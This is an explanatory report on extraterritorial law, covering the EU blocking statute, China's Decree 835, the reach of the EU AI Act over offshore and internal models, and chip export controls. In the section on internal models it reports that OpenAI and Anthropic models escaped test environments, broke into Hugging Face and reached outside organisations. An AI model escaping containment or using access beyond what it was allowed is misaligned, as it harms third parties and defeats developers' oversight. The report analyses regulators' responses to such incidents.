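Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank with a branch in Germany, bought its phone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland and always paid on time. On 16 November 2018, eleven days after the United States reimposed sanctions on the bank, Telekom ended the contracts with immediate effect. It did the same to at least four other companies with links to Iran. The Telekom group made about half of its turnover in the United States. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to continue the services for the normal notice periods, so the company gave notice again, this time without giving a reason.

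The case led to the main ruling on the statute, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021). The court held that the ban on complying with the listed laws applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything, because the threat of enforcement can be enough to make companies obey. A European company may still end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American law, the company must prove that it was not. Otherwise customers would rarely win, because the proof of a company's motive is usually in its confidential files.

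A national court can then cancel the termination and make the company keep serving the customer, unless the effect on the company would be disproportionate. In deciding this, the court must weigh the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of the company's losses in the United States. The court may also count it against the company if, like Telekom, it never asked for an exemption.

The ruling gave customers a means of enforcing the statute, but the proportionality test is a serious weakness. The companies with the most to lose in the United States are the most likely to obey American law, and the test gives them the best excuse for doing so. Governments have also done little to enforce the statute. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by a Palestinian human rights organisation that wants the EU to use it more, finds that EU countries have rarely applied it, and in different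 ways.

The next test of the statute may be the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States had already sanctioned several of the court's judges, and on 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself, allowing six months to wind down business. *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (Duval, 2026) argues that the statute could work better here than it did over Iran, because firms that supply the court with meals or electricity have much less to lose in the United States than international banks do. This argument is convincing for a Dutch caterer, but the court also needs banks, insurers and technology companies. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that these firms risk secondary sanctions. The statute could not help with suppliers in the United States, because American law binds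 them directly.

The Commission can add the sanctions to the annex without a vote in favour from the European Parliament or the member states, though either can object within two months. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the Commission to act before the wind-down period ends. *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating as Kallas Calls Blocking Statute* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort in November and that the Commission had set no date for using it.

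### China's Decree 835

China's commerce ministry has had blocking rules since January 2021. On 13 April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added a much broader set, Decree No. 835. The law firm Reed Smith explains the procedure:

1. The State Council's legal department decides whether a foreign measure is "improper". It considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens. It may also consider "other factors".
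2. Once the department has announced its finding, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so. The department can also send a prohibition order to a particular company or person.
3. Officials can put foreign organisations and individuals who promote the measure or take part in it on a "malicious entity list". China can then freeze their assets, refuse them visas, fine them, and ban them from trading or investing in China. It can do the same to companies they control.
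4. Chinese citizens and organisations that suffer harm can sue anyone who carried out the measure or helped to do so.

A company that disobeys a prohibition order can lose government contracts and the right to trade. Officials can also stop people from leaving the country, as they reportedly did with the founders of Manus. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission to comply with the foreign measure.

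Decree 835 gives officials far more discretion than the EU's statute. A European company can read the annex to see which American laws it must ignore, while a company in China has to wait for an announcement about almost any foreign measure. China can also impose much heavier penalties, because it can restrict a company's access to its whole market for obeying a foreign law.

China objects only to extraterritorial jurisdiction that it considers improper. In Article 4 of the decree, reprinted in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), China claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate nexus" to China. This test resembles the "genuine connection" that Western lawyers require and is equally vague. If another state claims jurisdiction over the same conduct, the decree proposes treaties or consultations.

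China first used Decree 835 against the EU. On 15 May its justice ministry declared an EU investigation of Nuctech improper because it demanded too much information from inside China. Nuctech is a Chinese maker of security equipment suspected of receiving unfair subsidies. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), it is unclear what the declaration requires of anyone outside China who answers the EU's questions. A subsidiary in the EU can hardly refuse to answer the Commission, so the declaration will probably matter most for documents and staff in China.

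Decree No. 834, on supply chains, came out about a week earlier and creates a similar risk for companies that investigate their Chinese suppliers. China could penalise a clothing company for asking a cotton mill about forced labour, even though American import law requires the company to ask.

### The first blocking order

China issued its first blocking order under the 2021 rules instead of the new decree. On 24 April 2026 OFAC sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, accusing it of buying Iranian oil. OFAC had sanctioned four other independent refineries the year before. According to Asia Times (2026), the US Treasury had already warned two unnamed Chinese banks in writing about transactions tied to Iran. On 28 April the Treasury warned financial institutions generally about the refineries.

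On 2 May the commerce ministry forbade Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with the sanctions on the five refineries. The order also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, whatever their head offices tell them. Violators can be fined, and the refineries can sue companies that cut them off.

The refineries were in a fairly good position to ignore the United States. Fortune (2026) notes that independent refiners usually depend less on American finance than the big state-owned ones. Hengli denies trading with Iran. It settles in yuan and has no American assets, according to Caixin Global (2026). Despite the order, refiners, traders and port officials told S&P Global that they still expected the United States to move against the industry's finances.

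The banks had the harder choice. Trivium China (2026) considered them the most exposed and thought the Chinese government expected them to follow the order even at the risk of American sanctions. It is difficult to know how many did, because banks have reason to hide from American officials that they kept a sanctioned refinery as a customer, or from Chinese officials why they dropped one.

### A bank that has to break one law

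The bank risks losing its dollar business if it keeps the refinery as a customer. If it drops the refinery, it loses the profit from that customer and risks punishment in China. The table illustrates this choice for three banks, using only invented figures.

| Bank | Expected loss if it keeps the refinery | Expected loss if it drops the refinery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Chinese bank | 30% × $20 billion = $6 billion | $0.1 billion + 50% × $5 billion = $2.6 billion | Drop |
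| Small regional Chinese bank | 90% × $0.1 billion = $0.09 billion | $0.02 billion + 50% × $0.5 billion = $0.27 billion | Keep |
| European bank with a Shanghai subsidiary | 10% × $40 billion = $4 billion | $0.05 billion + 100% × $3 billion = $3.05 billion | Drop |

The European bank drops the refinery, even though China is certain to expel the bank, because its dollar business is worth far more than its Chinese business. The small bank keeps the refinery, even though the United States is very likely to punish the bank.

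The large Chinese bank's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose its dollar business if it defies the United States. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent instead of 30, the expected loss from keeping the refinery falls to $2 billion, and it obeys China. Above 13 per cent, it drops the refinery.

Large banks have some reason to doubt the threat of sanctions. China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington’s Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the United States announced new sanctions on companies in mainland China and Hong Kong over Iran but left out the large Chinese banks. Beijing had warned that it would retaliate if the measures expanded significantly, and the two presidents were due to meet a month later. Size makes dollars especially valuable to one of the world's biggest banks, but it also gives the bank some protection, because cutting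 it off would disrupt a great deal of trade that has nothing to do with Iran.

China's threat is also less credible against its largest banks, because the state owns them and would bear much of the cost if they lost access to dollars. That gives it a reason to grant them exemptions or ignore violations. Both governments may prefer that the large bank quietly pass the refinery's account to a small one. China did something similar when it kept using the Bank of Kunlun for payments to Iran after the United States cut the bank off in 2012 for dealing with Iranian banks.

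### American pressure on Europe's digital rules

The United States also resists other governments' reach, and sometimes opposes their efforts to escape U.S. reach. In July 2026 it responded to the EU's fine on Google with a trade investigation. Its diplomats have also been arguing against "digital sovereignty", a loose term for policies that reduce a country's dependence on foreign technology.

The dispute intensified after 12 June 2026, when the Trump administration barred foreigners from using the most advanced models of the American AI company Anthropic. The company suspended access to the models worldwide. The administration lifted the ban later that month, but European politicians said the ban proved that the United States held a "kill switch" over technology they relied on. The Jerusalem Post's *Rubio tells diplomats to push back on tech 'kill switch' talk* describes a cable of 16 July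 in which the State Department told diplomats to call this claim exaggerated and to oppose requirements to store data locally and rules on moderating online content.

A second cable, dated 23 November, defends the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires technology companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Suppose a French hospital keeps its records with an American cloud provider in Paris. An American court can order the provider to produce them, but the GDPR does not recognise such an order unless it rests on an international agreement. The provider can ask the court to cancel the order, but the CLOUD Act gives it a specific right to do so only if the order conflicts with the law of a "qualifying" foreign government.

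France certifies cloud services that are legally and technically protected from demands from outside the EU, under a scheme called SecNumCloud. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would let public authorities across the EU favour such services. According to EconoTimes, the cable mentions both and gives diplomats until 19 December to raise American objections. In it, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that governments are using fears about American access to data to justify shutting American companies out of contracts. He has a point, since a rule that excludes American providers also helps their European competitors. But the US government does have the legal power to demand data from American providers, and a customer who wants to avoid this has few options other than choosing a provider outside American jurisdiction.

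This form of resistance is easier on companies than a blocking statute. The hospital's new provider can refuse to hand over the records without breaking American law, because American law does not apply to it.

### Rules made without a vote

Critics of extraterritorial leverage object that it lets one country's politicians govern people they don't answer to. A bank clerk in Istanbul who turned away a Russian customer in 2024, for example, was in effect carrying out an American order, though Turkish voters had no say in it and could not vote out the president who signed it.

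The usual reply is that states have always applied their laws to outsiders who choose to deal with them. A Canadian who sells toys in France must follow French safety rules without having voted for them. If France could not impose such rules, its voters would lose the protection they had chosen. This is a good defence of market-access conditions, which mainly protect people in the market, but a much weaker one of secondary sanctions. The Turkish bank's Russian business involved no American customers, and giving up dollars was hardly a realistic choice.

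Another reply is that the states concerned may already have agreed on the rule. France had joined the convention against bribery long before the United States fined Alstom, so American prosecutors were enforcing a standard that the French government had accepted. The case for leverage is weakest where the other government has openly rejected the rule, as the EU did over Iran. China's decree is open to the same criticism, since it forbids Europeans, who have no vote in China, to cooperate with an investigation.

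### Does heavy use drive states away?

The second, practical objection is that every time a state uses a chokepoint, it gives others a reason to build a way around it. The officials who get the immediate benefit will probably have left office before the harm appears.

Worldwide figures give this limited support so far. The dollar's share of official currency reserves fell from about 71 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. But much of the money went into the currencies of American allies such as Canada and Australia, which would be an odd choice for a government that mainly feared sanctions. Central banks' gold purchases are more consistent with that fear. They exceeded 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022, when Western governments froze Russia's reserves, to 2024.

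The dollar was on one side of 89 per cent of currency trades in April 2025, up slightly from three years earlier, according to a Bank for International Settlements survey. The yuan's share rose from 7 to 8.5 per cent over the same period. China's clearing system for international yuan payments handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, or roughly $100 billion per working day. The American system CHIPS was already clearing about sixteen times that amount a decade earlier.

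But states that want to escape American sanctions only need a way to pay without dollars for the trade the United States is trying to stop. The evidence of a shift away from the dollar is much stronger for that trade. Russian officials say that more than 90 per cent of Russia's trade with China is now in roubles and yuan. The United States can therefore lose its leverage over the main targets of its sanctions long before the dollar loses its general lead.

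INSTEX shows that a government can set up a payment channel, but the channel is of little use until companies on both sides want to use it. This is one reason the dollar is so hard to displace. A hospital, by contrast, can move its records to another cloud provider without waiting for anyone else to do the same. If Europe builds alternatives to American technology, it could therefore reduce its dependence on American cloud providers sooner than its dependence on American banks.

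## Do market-based AI laws cover models trained abroad?

A developer that trains an AI model in Singapore and sells it in Germany must follow the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act's duties depend on where a developer offers a model, so moving the training abroad does not avoid them. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU can also regulate the training itself, and about models that companies use only in-house.

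### When the AI Act applies

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, from an AI system, which is the working product built on a model. GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, a company with no office in the EU comes under the law if it does any of the following:

- It places a model or system on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time.
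- It puts a system into service in the EU, either by supplying it to a customer or by using it there itself.
- It provides or uses a system in another country, and somebody uses the system's output in the EU.

The July 2026 amendment to the Act left these rules alone.

The first rule is an ordinary market-access condition, and it covers free products as well as paid ones. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include offering it for download, through a cloud service or in a website's chatbot.

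The third rule stops companies from avoiding the law by keeping the software abroad. Suppose a bank in Madrid sends loan applications to a firm in Mumbai, which scores them with an AI system and emails back the results. The system never enters the EU, but the Act covers the firm because the bank uses the scores in Madrid. This rule applies only to AI systems, so it does not by itself impose the duties for general-purpose models.

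A developer can stay outside the Act by blocking European users, as many American newspapers did when the GDPR took effect. The law firm Weil advises American developers who want to do this to write contracts that exclude use in the EU. Otherwise a European company might build the model into its own product and bring the developer under the Act. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, gives no rights to companies based in the EU.

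### Duties and penalties

The provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts most free, open-source models from the first two duties.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce their serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk.

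A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act's fines for model providers do not fall on the representative, so appointing one, as with a GDPR representative, adds little to what the EU can seize. But the representative must resign and tell the AI Office if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, which leaves the provider without the representative it needs to sell lawfully.

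These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, lists the powers it gained that day, which include demanding documents, obtaining access to a model to test it and requiring the provider to reduce risks. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) notes that these powers apply wherever the provider is based, and that the Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer.

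The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore face a fine of up to 30 per cent of its turnover, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face at most 3 per cent, or €600 million.

The amendment also gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) includes on-site inspections among the Office's powers over those systems. But inspectors may not enter a data centre in Singapore without Singapore's permission, because the EU's jurisdiction to enforce its laws ends at its border. To learn how a company trained a model there, the Office depends on what the company is willing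 to show to keep selling in Europe.

### One model from training to sale

Pellan, an invented company, has all its staff and computers in Singapore. It trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold for systemic risk, and plans to sell it in the EU.

| Date | What Pellan does | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Plans the training run and starts it | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
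| May | Finishes training and tests the model in-house | Nothing yet, but Pellan will need records of this work later |
| June | Lets staff in Singapore use the model to write software | Probably nothing |
| September | Prepares the European launch | Appoint a representative and complete the documentation |
| 1 October | Sells access to customers in Germany | All the duties for models with systemic risk |
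| December | Learns that the model has caused a serious incident | Report it to the AI Office without undue delay |

Most of the duties formally start on 1 October, but Pellan has to begin the work earlier. Its documentation has to describe how it trained the model. Its risk assessment has to cover risks from development as well as use, so Pellan needs to have run tests and kept the results months beforehand. A rule about selling in Germany therefore affects what happens in a Singapore data centre, just as the EU's timber rules affect forests abroad.

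If Pellan cancels the European launch in September, most of these duties never begin. The January notification is a harder case. The European Commission tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But the Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market, so a developer with no plans to sell in Europe can argue that it has nothing to report.

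### Does EU copyright policy follow the training?

Training a model usually involves copying huge numbers of books, articles and pictures. EU law allows this "text and data mining" for commercial purposes unless the copyright owner has opted out. Singapore's law also allows it, but gives owners no right to opt out. If a publisher in Lisbon opts out, a developer in Paris may not copy its books for training, but Pellan may still copy them in Singapore.

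The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, applies this duty wherever the copying took place. Its stated purpose is a "level playing field", where no provider gains an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright rules.

Supporters treat this as a condition for entering the market, like the safety rules the EU sets for imported toys. In their view, the EU isn't claiming to govern copying in Singapore, just as it doesn't claim to govern foreign toy factories. The legal scholars Stieper and Denger go further and conclude that this makes EU copyright directives binding on private companies outside the EU.

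João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, raises two objections to Recital 106 in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*. The first is that a recital can explain a law but cannot create a duty, as the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held. The article requires a copyright policy but does not mention copying abroad, so Recital 106 would widen the rule it is supposed to explain.

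Quintais also argues that copyright is territorial, so whether copying is lawful depends on the law of the place where it happens. If Pellan did all its copying in Singapore, EU copyright law did not apply to that copying, and selling the finished model in Germany involves no further mining. Quintais adds that it would be strange to punish Pellan for breaking EU copyright law when it had obeyed the only copyright law that applied.

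Eleonora Rosati, another copyright scholar, replies that the copying is essential to a product sold in the EU, so courts should treat it as part of a wider activity connected to the EU. Quintais answers that EU law separates mining from making a model available, and that the AI Act distinguishes training a model from placing it on the market.

Alexander Peukert suggests a compromise, under which the duty would apply if the developer had copied from websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks ordinary copyright principles already lead to this result, because such copying has a clear connection to EU territory. This could cover much of the material that offshore developers use, but the outcome would depend on where each website rents its servers. If the Lisbon publisher rented servers in Virginia, copying from its site would not trigger the duty.

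Quintais argues persuasively that training a model in Singapore does not infringe European copyright, but whether the EU may keep that model out of its market is a separate question. A state can refuse goods because of how they were made abroad, even if the maker broke no law there, as the United States does with goods made by forced labour. The EU's problem is that it put its condition for models trained abroad in a recital. Lawmakers could fix this by moving the condition into an article, though critics would still object that the EU was exporting its copyright policy.

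For now the EU relies partly on a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it agree to respect opt-outs when they collect material from the web, wherever they do it. Quintais (2025) prefers this approach because the companies have accepted the rule. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, which contains the analysis, is a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google.

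The code leaves a gap when a developer uses a dataset that somebody else collected. The AI Act's copyright duties do not bind the collector unless it is itself a model provider. A November 2024 draft of the code would have required developers to check such datasets before signing contracts for them, but the final version of July 2025 dropped this requirement.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A copyright owner who relies on copyright law alone may have to prove where a model was trained. In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images sued the London company Stability AI for training its image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about the training during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

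Getty fell back on a rule about imports. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, it can be unlawful to import an "infringing copy" of a work. An article made abroad counts as one if making it in Britain would have broken British copyright law. The EU was aiming for this kind of rule in Recital 106, but the British Parliament put its rule in the statute. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, because training it in Britain on Getty's pictures without permission would have been unlawful.

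On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected the argument. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be a computer file, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it had never contained copies of Getty's pictures. Training had only adjusted the numbers that make up the model. Getty won a limited claim about its trade marks, which had appeared as watermarks on some pictures generated by early versions of the model.

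In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import rule. Under her reading, the rule bars importing pirated DVDs but allows importing a model trained on the same films, as long as the model does not store them. If Getty is right, selling a model in Britain could create liability for copying that took place entirely abroad.

The result may also depend on what the model contains. A week after the British ruling, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this amounted to reproducing them. A market-access condition like the one in Recital 106 avoids this issue because it applies to how the developer obtained the training material, regardless of what the model contains.

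### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a model internally for months before they release it, and some models never go on sale. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). In-house models are often a company's most capable, and staff may use them to develop the next generation.

Models that a company uses only internally can also do damage outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the incident to a research model that the company used only internally.

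The most natural reading of the AI Act leaves out a model used only inside the company that built it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models start when a provider places one on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, calls this a structural loophole. The law firm Weil also tells clients that purely internal use is generally outside the Act.

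Andrš argues that companies cannot assume this. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the best argument for covering internal models:

1. To make a model useful to its staff, a developer normally builds it into a system, with access to things like company code and computers.
2. The Act covers putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
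3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

The duties for general-purpose models would then start with internal use. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would, oddly, cover a company's weaker internal systems but exempt those built on its most powerful models.

The third step has the same weakness as the copyright rule because it depends on a recital to widen an article. Recital 97 also favours the companies by exempting models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

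The Commission takes a middle position based on that exception. Under its guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might meet the first test. A model that breaks into company records containing Europeans' personal data might meet the second. A model that only helps staff summarise meetings would probably meet neither.

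### The research exemption

Even if internal use counts, a developer may qualify for one of two research exemptions. One covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The other covers models and systems developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

Whether the second exemption covers a model that a company uses to build better models depends on what "scientific" means. Pistillo compares the AI Act with the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research from research aimed at products. There, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would count as scientific research, but using a powerful model to speed up work on next year's product would not.

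The analogy is reasonable but not decisive, because a company could instead cite the GDPR, which describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Pistillo's argument from the word "sole" is stronger, because few companies develop a large general-purpose model purely for science.

The first exemption is more useful to companies whose models escape during tests. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even if the agent hacks a real company.

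For a developer that trains offshore, the words "in the Union" may matter more than either exemption. If Pellan's engineers in Singapore use an unreleased model to design its successor, nobody is using it in the EU. The rule about output might apply to the system if they sent its results to colleagues in Paris, but Pellan could avoid this by not having staff there. When the successor goes on sale in Germany, the Act will apply to it, but would cover the earlier model only as part of the successor's risk assessment and documentation.

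### The Commission's first inquiries

The Commission is starting to test these arguments. In late August 2026 it confirmed that it had sent questions to providers of advanced models, according to Huxiu, which puts the number of providers at more than 30. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed security breaches by their own models. Anthropic's models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

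Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

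The Commission had not opened formal investigations by 6 December 2026. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

The case against the companies would apparently be that they failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far, since both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch takes an intermediate view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), arguing that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but that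 companies may not have to report similar incidents in future.

OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to pursue than most offshore developers would be, because both sell other models in the EU and so already have duties there and a reason to answer the Commission. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. If they did, it would have a stronger case under the effects doctrine in international law, but the AI Act has no general rule that covers a foreign model merely because it causes damage in Europe.

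The AI Office may struggle to investigate even companies that cooperate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit overseeing the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller.

### DeepSeek's answer to Italy

In January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular around the world, Italy's privacy regulator asked the company what personal data it collected, what it used to train its models and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

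This argument was weak under the GDPR because DeepSeek's app had been available in Italian app stores. On 30 January the regulator ordered the company to immediately stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

DeepSeek remained available in Italy after the order. Its app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, which made it harder to attract new users, but people could still use the website, and those who already had the app could keep it. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download. An order against the company does not affect copies it no longer controls, so Italians could still run the models on their own computers or through another company.

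DeepSeek later cooperated more with a different Italian authority, the competition regulator. That regulator opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. By January 2026, the regulator had closed the case in return for binding promises of better warnings. Adding a warning is a much smaller concession than ceasing to process Italians' data, so this does not show that DeepSeek would have obeyed the privacy order.

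In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner turned to the app stores instead, reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent Germans' data to China without adequate protection. Both companies have a lot to lose in Europe, so they are easier to pressure than DeepSeek. But this approach does not affect DeepSeek's website or its downloadable models.

### Other laws, other tests

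South Korea and several American states, including California and New York, have also passed laws on advanced AI, and these laws differ in how they determine whether a developer abroad is covered. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act has similar aims.

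| Law | Which developers abroad it covers | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, or whose system's output somebody uses there | August 2025 for model duties, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Those whose conduct affects the Korean market or users in Korea | January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
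| California's SB 53 | Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Those whose model somebody develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

South Korea has written the effects doctrine into its AI law. On paper, this goes further than the EU's rule, because it could cover a foreign developer that offers nothing in Korea. Foreign companies must also appoint a representative in Korea if they pass any of several thresholds, such as a million daily Korean users. But the maximum fine is trivial for a company of that size, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

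SB 53 has no territorial test, and it defines a developer by training rather than sales. This lets California regulate internal use directly, which the EU left to interpretation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and send summaries to the state's emergency services office. Huxiu reports that Illinois has gone further and made development itself a trigger for its law, though the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin when a company releases a model.

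New York's test is narrower as written, but a developer that sells access to its model nationwide will almost certainly have customers in New York. A developer that excludes New York customers and keeps its staff out of the state has a good argument that the law does not apply.

California could not enforce SB 53 against every developer its broad wording covers. A Californian court can hear a case only against a company with "minimum contacts" with the state, the same requirement that has protected foreign companies from Helms-Burton lawsuits. Most leading American developers easily meet it because they have their headquarters or many of their staff in California. If one of them moved its training to Singapore but stayed in San Francisco, SB 53 would still apply to the training. Pellan, with no staff, customers or property in California, could probably ignore the law.

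## Can export controls on chips reach training in foreign data centres?

Pellan, the invented developer in Singapore, could probably ignore California's AI law, but it could not train a model without chips. Most of the best AI chips come from American companies, mainly Nvidia, and American export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the United States. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has used that law to restrict who may rent large numbers of chips in foreign data centres.

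### How the law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the American export regulations. They apply to three kinds of goods outside the United States:

- Goods of American origin, however often they change hands. A Malaysian company that sells an American server to a firm in Vietnam may need an American licence.
- Foreign goods with controlled American parts, usually if the parts make up more than a quarter of the value.
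- Foreign goods that depend on American technology. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the regulations cover a chip made in Taiwan if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory's main equipment is.

The third kind matters most for AI, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but a Taiwanese company makes them. The rule can also cover chips that no American designed, since advanced chip factories everywhere use American machines and software.

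American officials cannot seize chips in Malaysia, but they can put a company on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by US export regulations. A data centre operator that needs new chips every few years has good reason to avoid being listed.

The controls on advanced chips date from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). At first a Chinese company could avoid them by buying chips for a subsidiary abroad. From November 2023 exporters needed a licence to supply the chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. The Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

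But a Chinese company could still rent chips abroad that it could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Malaysian data centre, for example, could lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a company in Beijing.

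### Chinese developers in other people's data centres

Several press reports describe Chinese companies training AI models in Southeast Asian data centres. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in the region.

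The most serious allegation concerns Kimi K3, a model released by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026 that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department and does not seem to have published evidence for it.

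The rental contracts are better documented than the training runs, and some of the largest contracts are for chips outside Southeast Asia. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* describes a deal worth more than $1.2 billion that gives Tencent three years' use of 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips near Osaka. ByteDance rents chips in Norway and Iceland from a London company, Nscale. A contract shows that a company had enough computing power to train a large model, but the company may have used it to run existing models for customers instead.

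### What the new rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. As an "interim final" rule, it is already binding, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. Unusually, BIS did not write the rule; its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the National Security Council and the Treasury, which also runs OFAC and the IRS.

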